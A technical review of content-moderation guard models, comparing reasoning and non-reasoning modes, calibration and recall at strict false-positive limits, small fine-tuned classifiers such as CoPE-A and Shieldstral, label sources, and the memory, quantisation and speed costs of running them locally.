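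Averaging the scores from several traces would recover some of the model's uncertainty, but only for texts on which the traces disagree. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, an NVIDIA study (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), a guard model labeled each training example four times, with a new trace each time. All four labels were correct for 85% of the examples, so averaging could separate at most the remaining 15%. Rescaling the scores with the usual methods wouldn't improve recall at a fixed false positive rate, because that recall depends only on the order of the scores, which these methods leave unchanged.

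Models that answer without a reasoning trace can also make confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, a guard model that answers directly, was among the most accurate it tested but made many errors with over 90% confidence. The problem also varies among reasoning models. On scientific questions, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that scores clustered at the extremes in gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, but less so in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The paper suggests that comparing several options in the trace preserves more of the model's uncertainty, though it didn't test this by changing the training. If the pattern carries over to moderation, it would affect gpt-oss-20b, the small model that came closest to the proprietary ones on Bluesky.

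### Combining the two modes

Chegini and colleagues' most promising remedy is to run the model in both modes and average the two scores:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{on}} + p_{\text{off}}\right)$$

Averaging the two scores works because they carry different information. When the score with reasoning is almost exactly 0 or 1, every text that the reasoning trace labels harmful gets an average of at least 0.5, and every other text gets at most 0.5. Within each group, the score without reasoning decides the order. A harmless text reaches the top of the list only if the trace labels it harmful and its score without reasoning is also high.

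The researchers present the remedy mainly for checking answers against a source. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the combined score. Reasoning helped here because the model already raised few false alarms. The appendix includes safety results for the five untuned models in the table above. Their combined scores were at most 1 point below the better mode in accuracy and at most about 3 points below it in recall at the strict limit. Compared with switching reasoning off, the combined score therefore improves recall only slightly, but the operator doesn't have to give up accuracy.

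Telling the model to use the label "Unsafe" only when it is at least 90% certain also helps. With reasoning on, this instruction raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat at the strict limit from 21.5% to 40.1%, but answers without reasoning still did better overall.

If a hosted service doesn't return the model's probabilities, customers can prompt the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100, but this is a poor substitute. At a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B's average recall was 30.6% using its probabilities with reasoning off. Using stated confidence, it was 10.0% with reasoning off and 15.5% with reasoning on. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, which leaves too few distinct scores to set a precise threshold. Under a strict limit on false positives, a local model might therefore beat a somewhat more accurate hosted one that returns only text.

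### Training with and without traces

Experiments that switch off reasoning in a model trained on traces have a weakness, because the model must answer in a form it wasn't trained on. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama model was 3 points less accurate than before fine-tuning. A model trained to answer directly might have done better, so a fair test of whether traces are worth training on needs two models, one trained on traces and one on direct answers.

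Liu and colleagues ran such a test for GuardReasoner, using a corpus of about 127,000 examples, and training on reasoning traces appeared to help substantially. They scored models by average F1 at detecting harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 74.7% after training on labels and 81.0% after training on traces. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 67.5% and 83.3%.

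The label-only scores are suspicious, however. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on the same data. It had scored 78.9% when trained on only one of the four datasets, and most of its drop after training on all four was in recognising refusals. The gap between label-only and reasoning training looks more like a problem with how the researchers trained the baseline than a benefit of reasoning.

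*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) repeated the comparison on the GuardReasoner corpus and the same test sets. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 81.35% with reasoning traces and 81.42% without, each averaged over three training runs. Na's label-only model scored almost 7 points higher than Liu and colleagues' label-only model and matched their model with traces. The standard deviation across runs was up to 0.4 points, so a 95% interval for the effect of traces is about −1.0 to +0.8 points. In T5, an older and smaller model, traces lowered the score from 80.0% to 73.0%. Na treats that result as secondary because mistakes early in a generated trace may have compounded.

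Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder, on the labels alone. It scored 82.90%, while the released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 82.05%. At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and GuardReasoner's was 10.1%, a gap close to the one Chegini and colleagues found between modes. LeanGuard has a different design and newer pretraining, so these results can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but they show that a model can score high on these benchmarks without reasoning traces. Na extends the matched comparison to 3-billion-parameter models in the conclusion, but the published results include no label-only model of that size built on the same base.

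The GuardReasoner study also compared its models with the proprietary models of its day. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro (79.9%), GPT-4 (79.6%) and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview (74.6%). Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its average from 73.7% to 78.6%, while GPT-4 gained only 0.3 points. The comparison favours GuardReasoner, which was trained on data from the same sources as several of the test sets. The proprietary models also refused 25% to 46% of the requests, and the researchers counted each refusal as "harmful" or "refusal".

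### Whether the trace produces the verdict

If traces don't improve accuracy, the model may have settled on its verdict before writing them. Na looked for signs of this in a GuardReasoner-style model. When the model wrote several new traces for each text, the majority verdict differed from the original one for 5.08% of texts. Na also fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the verdict and applied it to earlier states. The classifier's average confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the trace and at the end. Na's second study, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), found that new traces changed 2.5% of a different guard model's verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images.

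A reasoning trace may affect a model's verdict even if the verdict stays the same across different traces. If every trace the model writes about a given post pushes it towards the same verdict, new traces won't change the outcome, but removing the trace might. Constant average confidence is also weak evidence that the trace has no effect, because confidence could rise for some texts and fall for others.

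Removing the reasoning trace is more informative, and in some models it changes many verdicts. Without reasoning, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless texts in Chegini and colleagues' test. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged only 63 others. Its overall accuracy still fell, so it must have missed more violations. Reasoning made this model less likely to flag both harmless texts and violations.

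The strongest evidence that models decide early comes from research on whether chatbots refuse requests, rather than on classification. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b. From a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning trace, they could predict whether it would refuse. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the prediction rated the refused request as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time. With the first fifth of a trace fixed, different continuations rarely changed the outcome. Yet switching reasoning off changed the usual outcome for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request, so the trace still affects some decisions. Labelling someone else's text may work differently.

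Operators therefore have another reason, besides the invented material OpenAI warns about, not to treat a trace as a record of why a model flagged a post. Training on traces that were written to explain an already known label adds to the problem. NVIDIA's researchers also gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct labels when it wrote their traces, and they had to filter out traces that mentioned the labels.

### Where reasoning seems to help

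Sreedhar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning than Na did. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts and answers, with and without reasoning traces. They also trained a dual-mode model on a mixture of the two, with a marker in each prompt to switch reasoning on or off. They repeated the main experiments with Gemma 3 4B. *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a guard model of this kind that NVIDIA released later, with traces one sentence long.

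The table shows F1 in percent, first on standard safety benchmarks and then on custom policies, whose rules can contradict ordinary ideas of harm. For example, the message "I want to see blood" is acceptable under a policy for a game that allows violence.

| | Standard, without traces | Standard, with traces | Custom, without traces | Custom, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two separately trained models** | | | | |
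| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| **One model, reasoning switched off or on** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.7 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Nemotron 4B (released model) | 84.8 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 86.8 |

On the standard benchmarks, the dual-mode Llama model did as well with reasoning off as with it on, and better than the model trained only on labels. Training on reasoning traces may therefore help even if the finished model never writes one. Gemma was an exception, scoring 1.4 points higher with reasoning on.

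Switching reasoning on helps more with custom policies, but the benefit is uneven. Llama's 3.3-point gain comes almost entirely from one benchmark, CoSA, where the model judges texts for settings such as a game studio or a film production. F1 rose from 81.8% to 88.2% on CoSA, but by only half a point on the other benchmark, DynaGuardrail. CoSA scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 points between repeated runs of the same reasoning model. Gemma gained only 0.3 points on custom policies, although Sreedhar and colleagues say its results follow the same trend, particularly on those policies.

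Trace length also mattered more for custom policies. On the standard benchmarks, Llama models trained on one-sentence traces matched those trained on traces of about 300 tokens, but on custom policies they scored 85.4%, compared with 87.8% for the models trained on longer traces.

Sreedhar and colleagues also report that traces let a model learn from fewer examples. A model trained on 5,000 examples with traces scored 84.2% on the standard benchmarks, slightly above a model trained on labels from the full dataset of about 87,000. But they didn't train a label-only model on 5,000 examples, so the traces may not be the reason that so few examples were enough. Llama already scored 77.4% before this training, and labels alone might have produced the same gain from equally few examples. Na's encoder, for instance, came within about 1.5 points of its full score with a quarter of its training labels.

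Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from the metric. Sreedhar and colleagues report only F1 at the default threshold, where Chegini and colleagues also usually found a benefit from reasoning. Nobody has published the NVIDIA models' recall at a 1% false positive rate, so they could have the same weakness.

Differences in training may account for much of the rest. On standard benchmarks, traces improved NVIDIA's Llama models by 0.9 points, barely more than the largest gain consistent with Na's experiment, 0.8 points. Part of NVIDIA's gain could also be chance, because the variation it published for the full-data models comes from repeated answers by one trained model, not from repeated training. Gemma's gain of 2.3 points is harder to reconcile with Na's result. The base models, datasets and sources of the traces all differed, and no experiment has varied these one at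 a time.

The remaining difference is the task. Na tested only fixed notions of harm and expects reasoning traces to help with rules that require several steps. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of task by switching reasoning on and off in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5. When the models had to list every type of violation in a post from a fixed set, reasoning lowered the F1 score, averaged over the types, from 0.57 to 0.47 for DeepSeek and from 0.58 to 0.52 for GLM. When the rules changed with the setting, so that insults were allowed in an esports chat but not in shopping reviews, reasoning raised DeepSeek's F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM's from 0.57 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of the three models that labelled the texts, which may have favoured whichever mode it used for labelling.

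These rules are still simple lists of what a setting forbids. In the SafePyramid test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b failed almost completely once rules interacted, even though it reasoned. Reasoning clearly isn't enough for a model of that size to handle such policies. SafePyramid didn't test the model with reasoning switched off, so it is unknown whether it would do even worse.

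## Small models trained for moderation

Fine-tuning on labelled posts put Gemma ahead of OpenAI's o3 in three Southeast Asian languages. The labels gave Gemma information that o3 didn't have about how particular people apply a rule, including habits that nobody wrote down.

If a trained small model beats a prompted frontier model at a task, an operator can replace the hosted service for that task, but only with enough labeled examples. The result doesn't show that the small model matches the frontier model at understanding text, or that it would keep its lead under a new rule or on another platform. Like the LeanGuard encoder, the trained models in this section output a single word, so their results are not evidence about small models that reason.

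### Fifteen Reddit communities

*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used 150,000 comments, 10,000 from each of 15 popular Reddit communities. Moderators had removed about half of them. For each community, the researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on 8,000 of its comments and tested them on the other 2,000. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They did not fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Cohere's large open-weight model Command R+. Every model was given the comment, the one before it and the community's rules, and output true or false.

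The table gives averages over the 15 communities, in percent.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the community** | | | |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 77.9 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| **Prompted only** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 76.3 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.8 | 77.0 | 43.3 |
| Command R+ | 60.5 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
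| Mistral NeMo 12B, before training | 61.3 | 81.5 | 27.2 |

Zhan and colleagues report that the small models were 11.5% more accurate on average, by which they mean percentage points. The last row shows where that lead came from. Before training, Mistral NeMo was 4.5 points less accurate than GPT-4o. Training added almost 17 points and put it 12 ahead. (The untrained Llama and Gemma scored near chance, but those versions had no training in following instructions, so they make a poor baseline.)

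The researchers describe the small models as having better recall and the large ones as having better precision, but most of the precision advantage comes from Command R+, which flagged very little. GPT-4o's average precision was slightly lower than Mistral's. Based on the averages, Mistral wrongly flagged about 22% of the comments moderators had left up, and GPT-4o about 13%. If 50 of 1,000 comments deserved removal, roughly the rate earlier research found on Reddit, Mistral would catch 39 of them and wrongly flag about 210 others, while GPT-4o would catch 22 and wrongly flag about 125. Around 15% of either model's flags would be correct.

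Zhan and colleagues also tested samples in which 1%, 5% or 10% of comments were violations, and Mistral kept its lead. This adds less than it appears to. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random violation above a random harmless comment. For a model that answers only yes or no, that reduces to

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

The AUC in this test is the same as accuracy on a balanced test set, and it doesn't change with the share of violations. With 5% violations, the average AUC over the two communities tested was 0.785 for Mistral and 0.687 for GPT-4o, compared with average accuracies of 78.3% and 68.4% on the same communities' balanced sets. The test therefore seems to repeat the main result and doesn't show how either model would do under a strict limit on false alarms.

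Mistral's lead over GPT-4o was largest where removals depend on local standards. In a community for science questions, GPT-4o caught 13% of the removed comments and Mistral caught 76%. In a community for expert answers about history, GPT-4o caught 25% and Mistral 77%. A short, polite answer with no evidence may break the rules there, but a model screening for abuse would probably not flag it. On a film forum, GPT-4o was only three points less accurate than Mistral.

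GPT-4o may also have been given the wrong rules. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, but the researchers fetched each community's rules from Reddit when they ran the study. Rules written after the comments were moderated would mislead a prompted model more than a model trained on 8,000 decisions from that period.

Adding two or four examples to the prompt hardly helped GPT-4o, though four examples carry far less information than 8,000. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash more examples from Bluesky, with ten moderated posts for each label and ten safe posts. It reached an F1 of 0.59 on random posts, compared with 0.60 when given the written policy instead. Neither study fine-tuned a proprietary model on the same labels, so neither can separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model.

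Much of what the small models learned did not transfer to other communities. Zhan and colleagues point out that the best model borrowed from another community beat the best large model in all three communities they examined closely, but they picked that model after seeing its test scores. The average borrowed model was 69% accurate on the film forum and 64% on an interview forum, compared with 80% and 73% for GPT-4o. On the science forum, the average borrowed model was 58% accurate and GPT-4o was 54% accurate.

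The hosted model, GPT-4o, also changed during the study. Its recall on these comments fell from 55.7% in the May 2024 release to 44.7% in the August release. Mistral's lead in accuracy would have been 10 points against the May release.

### Training a model to read the policy

CoPE-A-9B, which Zentropi released in December 2024, is meant to follow new rules without retraining. It takes any written policy and a text, and answers 1 if the text violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoPE* how they trained it from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

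They call their main idea contradictory example training. The same text appears in the training data several times, under different policies that give it different labels. A broad hate-speech policy might forbid subtle slights against many groups, while a narrow one forbids only threats of violence against a few. A demeaning joke is then labeled a violation under the first policy and permitted under the second. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like must get one of the two examples wrong.

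How strongly this pushes a model to read the policy depends on how many texts get conflicting labels. Let q be the share of policies under which a given text is a violation. A model that ignores the policy does best by always giving that text its more common label, so over N texts its accuracy can be at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(q_i,\; 1-q_i)$$

On a text that violates three policies out of five, a model that ignores the policies can be right at most 60% of the time. But if only a fifth of the texts are split that way and the rest have the same label under every policy, the model could still be right 92% of the time overall. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report how many texts had conflicting labels.

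The method also needs policies that are clear enough to have one right answer for each text. To write them, the team used a procedure it calls binocular labelling:

1. A person drafts a policy with a definition, a list of what violates it, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.
2. Claude 3 Opus rewrites the policy in different words with the same meaning, and a person tidies the result.
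3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs GPT-4 in several reasoning passes, labels the same texts under both wordings.
4. The team reads the texts on which the two sets of labels differ, chooses the more faithful label for each, and rewrites whatever in the policy caused the confusion.
5. The team repeats the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9, then makes a last round of corrections by hand.

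The team then wrote four stricter or looser versions of each policy and put them through the same steps. In some subject areas, it also made three to five smaller changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. One starting policy could produce 15 to 25 policies, each with its own labels for the same texts. The finished dataset had about 60,000 labels, according to Zentropi's *CoPE-A*, the page that accompanies the model.

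The procedure greatly reduces how much people have to read, because they look only at the disagreements. If GPT-4 makes the same mistake with both wordings, though, the labels agree and nobody checks them. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the 0.9 threshold as agreement between human readers, but in the procedure it measures how consistently one AI tool applies two versions of a policy.

### CoPE-A-9B against GPT-4o

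The table gives F1 in percent, with precision and recall in brackets. Ethos is a public hate-speech dataset. Zentropi's team built the other test sets.

| | CoPE-A-9B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 (89 / 93) | 87 (97 / 78) |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84 (80 / 88) | 84 (91 / 78) |
| Toxic speech | 90 (93 / 87) | 75 (64 / 89) |
| Sexual content | 89 (96 / 83) | 82 (95 / 72) |
| Self-harm | 88 (83 / 93) | 88 (84 / 93) |
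| Harassment | 73 (69 / 78) | 30 (100 / 17) |

Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that CoPE-A equals or exceeds frontier models in seven areas of harm, but their tables cover only five, with no scores for violent threats or drug sales. They also don't give the number of texts in each test, so we can't tell whether a four-point lead on hate speech could be due to chance.

The harassment result is the most lopsided and probably the least informative. For every 100 harassing texts, CoPE-A caught 78 and raised about 35 false alarms, while GPT-4o caught 17 and raised none. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 50 on the same test, 20 points above GPT-4o, by flagging far more texts. GPT-4o evidently applied this policy very narrowly. A differently worded prompt might have changed that, and the test can't show whether CoPE-A or GPT-4o is better at separating harassment from other text.

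CoPE-A and GPT-4o tied on Ethos, the only test set from outside the company. CoPE-A caught ten more of every hundred hateful texts but raised about 22 false alarms to GPT-4o's 8. Scores on Ethos also differ little among models trained for moderation. Llama Guard 3 scored 83 and ShieldGemma 82, although neither can adapt to new policies as CoPE-A is meant to.

The internal tests favour CoPE-A, even though the team kept some texts and some policy versions out of training. The same people wrote both the training and held-out policies as variations on the same starting policies, and apparently labelled the texts by the same procedure. AdaGuard and DynaGuard had the same kind of advantage on their makers' tests. Zentropi acknowledges that it had to validate CoPE-A largely on internal data, because public datasets seldom include the exact policy their labellers used.

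It is also unclear how much the training improved Gemma 2 9B, because the only small model the paper tests without such training is Llama 3.1 8B. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of models without task-specific training, Gemma 2 9B ranked first of five with an F1 of 0.82, and Llama 3.1 8B ranked last with 0.44. Some of CoPE-A's 18-point lead over Llama on hate speech may therefore come from Gemma itself rather than from the training.

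A direct test of whether CoPE-A's labels depend on the policy would use only texts that have opposite labels under two policies. The CoPE paper doesn't report such a test. On one, the LPG guard model changed its verdict in just 7% of cases. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, show why ordinary scores can't replace this kind of test. In their illustration, a model gives the same answers under two criteria and labels two of three texts correctly under each, but only one text correctly under both.

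They then applied separate criteria for offensive wording, harmful intention and usable instructions to four prompted models. When the criteria for harmful intention and usable instructions called for different verdicts, the models often gave the same verdict on both. GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the online comments with offensive wording but only 33% of those with harmful intention. Prompted frontier models therefore seem to lack some of the skill that contradictory examples are supposed to teach. Nobody appears to have run this test on CoPE-A.

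GPT-4o was also over a year old when the paper came out in December 2025, and GPT-5 was already on sale. Zentropi used the newer GPT-5.4 to test CoPE-A's successor, CoPE-B-A4B, which it built on the larger Gemma 4 26B. In Wikimedia's public engineering log *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing*, staff describe running first CoPE-A and then its successor on their own servers so that colleagues could refine policies with them. The log contains no accuracy figures.

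### Shieldstral

Mistral's Shieldstral, from July 2026, has 3 billion parameters, a third as many as CoPE-A. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (*Shieldstral*, 2026) trained it to answer one yes-or-no question about a text or an image, such as "Does this content promote violence?" An operator can set a threshold on the probability of "yes".

The training set has 54.1 million examples, about 900 times as many as CoPE-A's. Most come from public datasets and were rewritten as questions. The principle is similar to Zentropi's, but it uses questions instead of policies. The same harmful text appears with a question it matches, where the right answer is yes, and with a question about a similar kind of harm, where the right answer is no. For 4.4 million examples, a language model rewrote harmless texts to contain one kind of harm but not a similar one.

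Calvi and colleagues compared Shieldstral with ten guard models, none of which is a proprietary frontier model. The most useful comparison is with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, run at its highest reasoning setting. The table gives F1 in percent. The scores for individual benchmarks come from Mistral's description of Shieldstral, reproduced by FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models.

| | Shieldstral 3B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
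|---|---|---|
| Average on text | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| ToxicChat | 84.1 | 79.8 |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 88.1 | 87.3 |
| WildGuardTest, answers | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Aegis 2.0, answers | 87.2 | 75.2 |
| RTP-LX, prompts in 28 languages | 70.3 | 83.9 |
| Unfamiliar policies | 91.3 | 94.1 |

The equal averages conceal a large weakness in some languages. On Indonesian prompts, Shieldstral scored 55.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 78.5.

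In OpenAI's own tests, its proprietary model gpt-5-thinking scored about three points below Shieldstral's result on ToxicChat and about two points below it on the moderation set. However, the prompts differed, and Shieldstral's training may have included other examples from the same public datasets. Nobody has published results for Shieldstral and GPT-5 under the same conditions.

The test on unfamiliar policies is a better measure of flexibility, because the researchers wrote its categories separately from the training ones and used different language models to generate the texts. Shieldstral came within three points of a model nearly seven times its size. But the test has the same form as part of the training data. An earlier version of Shieldstral, trained only on public data, reached an F1 of 61.1% on a similar validation set, and adding the generated examples raised that to 84.4%. The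 base model flagged nothing and was right on 37.8% of the validation texts, so the other 62.2% were violations. Flagging every text would therefore give an F1 of about 77%, well above the version trained on public data.

In the test on unfamiliar policies, even the texts whose correct answer is "no" are harmful; some contain kidnapping when the question is about physical violence. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence that a model will raise few false alarms on ordinary posts. Shieldstral raised many in an outside test, in which Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy and their random sample of posts. It caught 23 of the 24 violations but wrongly flagged about 315 harmless posts, a third of the total. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 16 violations and raised only 13 false alarms.

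These results may understate Shieldstral's performance, because Mistral recommends asking about one policy at a time and Bluesky's policy covers nine labels. A higher threshold would also have removed some false alarms, though the researchers didn't report how many. Still, Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose open-weight model with no moderation training, raised 22 false alarms with the same policy. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.24, less than half of Gemma's.

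### Where the labels come from

Several small models that compete with proprietary ones were trained on those models' outputs. GPT-4 produced most of CoPE-A's labels through SafetyKit, and GPT-4o wrote the reasoning traces for GuardReasoner. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the classifier that many researchers use to score attacks on the HarmBench benchmark is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on GPT-4's annotations. Some test labels come from proprietary models too. Zhang, Peng and Loftin derived theirs from GPT-4.1 scores, and people checked only a sample.

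A student model can still become more accurate than its teacher. If GPT-4 mislabels 10% of texts at random, a model trained on enough of its labels will mostly learn the correct rule, because the mistakes have no pattern to learn. CoPE-A also benefited from human corrections and from a tool that read each text several times. But if GPT-4 consistently treats a certain kind of joke as hateful, the student will learn to do the same. A test labeled by GPT-4 will then count that mistake as correct, as the toxicity benchmarks could with Perspective's mistakes.

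Training labels can also come from sources other than proprietary models. Zhan and colleagues used the decisions of Reddit moderators, so their labels contain the moderators' errors rather than a proprietary model's. Calvi and colleagues used an open-weight model to check the labels in public datasets and discarded every example whose label didn't match the model's. This removes many wrong labels, but it probably also removes correctly labelled examples that were hard for the checking model, which are the ones that would have taught a small model the most.

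## Memory, speed and cost on local hardware

A small model is useful to an outsider only if it runs fast enough for the job on a machine they can afford. The published accuracy figures don't measure this. On its page for CoPE-B-A4B, Zentropi promises "consumer-GPU inference cost" but specifies a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest card in Nvidia's current consumer line has 32 gigabytes.

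### How much memory a model needs

The parameters take up most of the memory. The rest is working memory, which grows with the length of each text and with the number of texts that the card processes at once:

$$\text{memory in bytes} \;\approx\; \frac{N \cdot b}{8} \;+\; k \cdot T \cdot B \;+\; \text{overhead}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits per parameter. T is the length of a text in tokens, including the reasoning trace, and B is the number of texts being processed at once. k is the number of bytes per token in the KV cache, the data the model keeps so that it doesn't have to process earlier text again.

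The table compares the first term with published sizes, in gigabytes.

| | Parameters | 16 bits, calculated | 16 bits, published | 4 bits, calculated | 4 bits, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 9B model | 9 billion | 18 | – | 4.5 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 61 | 61.8 | 15.3 | 20.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 41.8 | 41.8 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | 25.2 billion | 50.4 | about 52 | 12.6 | 16.9 (base model) |

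The Qwen3 figures are peak memory use, measured in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), so they include some working memory. The 4-bit sizes exceed the calculated sizes mainly because developers keep some parameters at higher precision and store scaling factors alongside the rest. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists a 4-bit file of Gemma 4 26B, the model from which Zentropi built CoPE-B-A4B, at 16.9 gigabytes, or 5.4 bits per parameter.

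According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), 19.1 billion of gpt-oss-20b's parameters use 4.25 bits each, which takes 10.2 gigabytes. If the other 1.8 billion use 16 bits each, they add 3.6 gigabytes, for a total of 13.8. The model therefore fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes, but only if the software keeps the parameters compressed. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) measured 41.8 gigabytes for the same model before it had read any text. That is what 20.9 billion parameters need at 16 bits each, so the software had apparently decompressed them. A user with that setup would run out of memory on any consumer card and might wrongly conclude that the model is too big.

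CoPE-B-A4B should fit on a 24-gigabyte card when quantised to 4 bits, like its base model. In May 2026 Zentropi listed quantised versions only as a future plan. The licence lets anyone make them, but Zentropi's published scores are for the 16-bit model.

Working memory is harder to predict because k varies a lot between designs. The research group Epoch AI allows 6.6 gibibytes for a text of 8,000 tokens and 2 gibibytes for overhead (a gibibyte is 7% larger than a gigabyte). On those assumptions, the largest 4-bit model that fits has about 27 billion parameters on a 24-gigabyte card and 40 billion on a 32-gigabyte card. A trace of 20,000 tokens would raise the cache to about 15 gibibytes and lower both limits. Moderation usually needs much less memory per post because posts are short, but an operator who labels 64 posts at once needs room for 64 short traces.

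Three of the models in the table are mixtures of experts. gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for each token, so it does about a sixth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. But it may need different experts for each token, and fetching them from the computer's main memory would be slow, so all of them have to stay on the graphics card. According to Epoch AI, a mixture of experts usually does better than a dense model with as many parameters as it uses per token, but worse than a dense model with as many parameters as it has in total. Someone whose main constraint is memory may therefore do better with a dense model.

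### What quantisation does to accuracy

gpt-oss-20b's scores on Bluesky and in the policy tests already include any loss from quantisation, because OpenAI trained and released the model with its expert parameters in the 4-bit format. For most other models, developers publish 16-bit scores but users run a compressed copy.

The loss is usually small on general benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects the published measurements for models of 9 to 20 billion parameters. 4-bit versions with 16-bit arithmetic lost 0.4 to 1.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and some lost 4 points on school mathematics problems. Many of the other differences were smaller than the benchmark's sampling error, which none of the sources had reported.

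There is little evidence on how quantisation affects safety classification, and the results are mixed. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that quantisation typically reduced accuracy by 1% to 4%, but that Llama 2 7B lost 14% on a toxicity task at 4 bits. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), a paper from Meta, reports that a 4-bit guard model had a higher F1 and fewer false alarms in English than the 16-bit version, and an equal or higher F1 in five of eight other languages. However, the 4-bit model was seven times smaller, and going from 16 bits to 4 explains only a factor of four. The developers must have changed more than the precision, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of quantisation. Both results concern models from 2024 or earlier.

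A small average loss can also include a large loss on one kind of harm. *SafeVision* (2025) tested an image guard model with its cache stored at 4 bits. The score fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on the main test set, but from 97.0% to 87.8% on a set of cigarette images. This is a reason to check each category separately, but not an estimate of the loss for text, because the kind of model and the use of quantisation are different.

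Accuracy can stay level while individual answers change. In *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1% at 4 bits and 77.3% at 16 bits, but 2.7% of its answers were different, because most of the gains and losses in correct answers cancelled out. At 2 bits, 10.7% of answers changed and accuracy fell to 74.6%. In moderation, the changes may not cancel out as much, because nearly all posts are harmless. If quantisation made a model flag an extra 0.5% of harmless posts, it would raise 495 more false alarms in a batch of 100,000 posts with 1% violations, but accuracy would drop by only about half a percentage point.

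Using more bits doesn't always produce higher scores. In the Finnish study, Llama 3.1 70B scored 95.3% at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and 65.1% at 8 bits. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model of the same size, fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits. Losses that large suggest a fault in how the software handled those models rather than an inevitable effect of 8-bit storage. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), most of the loss at 2 bits came from answers that the researchers' program couldn't read.

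None of these tests measures a current moderation model's recall at a 1% false positive rate before and after quantisation, which is what an operator would want to know. The experiment is cheap, since anyone can rent a data-centre card for a few hours, label a few thousand posts with the 16-bit model, label them again at home with the compressed one, and read the posts on which the two differ.

### Labelling 100,000 posts

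To generate one token, a graphics card has to read every parameter the model uses for that token. A dense model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top consumer card, reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most about 110 tokens a second when it processes one post at a time. If it processes several posts together, such as 64, it can read the parameters once for all of them. Total speed then rises steeply with the number of posts until the card's arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

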